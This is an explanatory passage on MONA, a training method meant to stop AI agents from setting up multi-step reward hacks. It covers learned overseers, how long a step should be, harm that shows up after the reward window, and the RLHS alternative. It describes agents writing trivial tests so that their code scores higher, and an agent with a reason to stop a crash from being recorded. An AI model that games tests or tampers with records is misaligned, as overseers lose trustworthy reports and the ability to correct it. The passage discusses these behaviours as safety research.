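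Replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one has worked poorly so far. Heath trained two simple models to predict intended behaviour and hacking in Camera Dropbox, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The models also learned from examples of the hack, which a real overseer might not recognise.

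### How much fits into one step

The protection depends on what counts as a step. If the coding agent wrote its tests and its code in a single turn, and the program scored the turn as a whole, trivial tests would again score higher, 1.06 to 0.79, even with w = 0. A window of one turn therefore rules out fewer plans as agents do more per turn.

In the interview, Lindner advises choosing the longest step within which the model can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. An overseer might assess an agent's approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. Shorter steps are easier to judge, but they require more judgements and leave the agent less room to find a good solution on its own.

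Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because hacks were still fairly easy to detect and correct. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer follow. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which discusses the same idea under an earlier name, also treats it as a modest safety measure rather than a complete solution.

### Harm that comes after the window

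The cut-off removes the incentive to avoid late harm along with the incentive to prepare a hack. In the variant of the backup example where the deletion earns +1 at once and the loss of 10 comes eleven steps later, ordinary training without decay penalises the deletion even if nobody foresaw the loss. With w = 0 and no approval, the deletion scores +1 because the later loss is not counted.

An overseer can correct this, but only using what they know. An overseer who thinks the task will need the backup with probability p would subtract 10p, making deletion unattractive if p is above 0.1. One who doesn't realise this is the only copy would subtract nothing. In a reply to a reader of the blog post, a MONA author recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action when an agent operates a computer. That would reveal a wrong click, but not a loss eleven steps later.

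*RLHS* (2025) takes the opposite approach and shows evaluators a simulation of what happens after a chatbot gives advice. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, chatbots trained this way gave more useful advice than those trained on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The method targets advice that sounds good now but turns out badly, a single-step hack that MONA does not address. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks, as the frozen model did in the loan task.

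A designer might try to get both kinds of protection by cutting off late rewards and keeping late penalties. The agent would then have a reason to avoid a crash, but also a reason to stop anyone from recording it. Late penalties are safest when the agent can't influence the record. For example, a crash report from a customer's system is harder to tamper with than a test the agent wrote.
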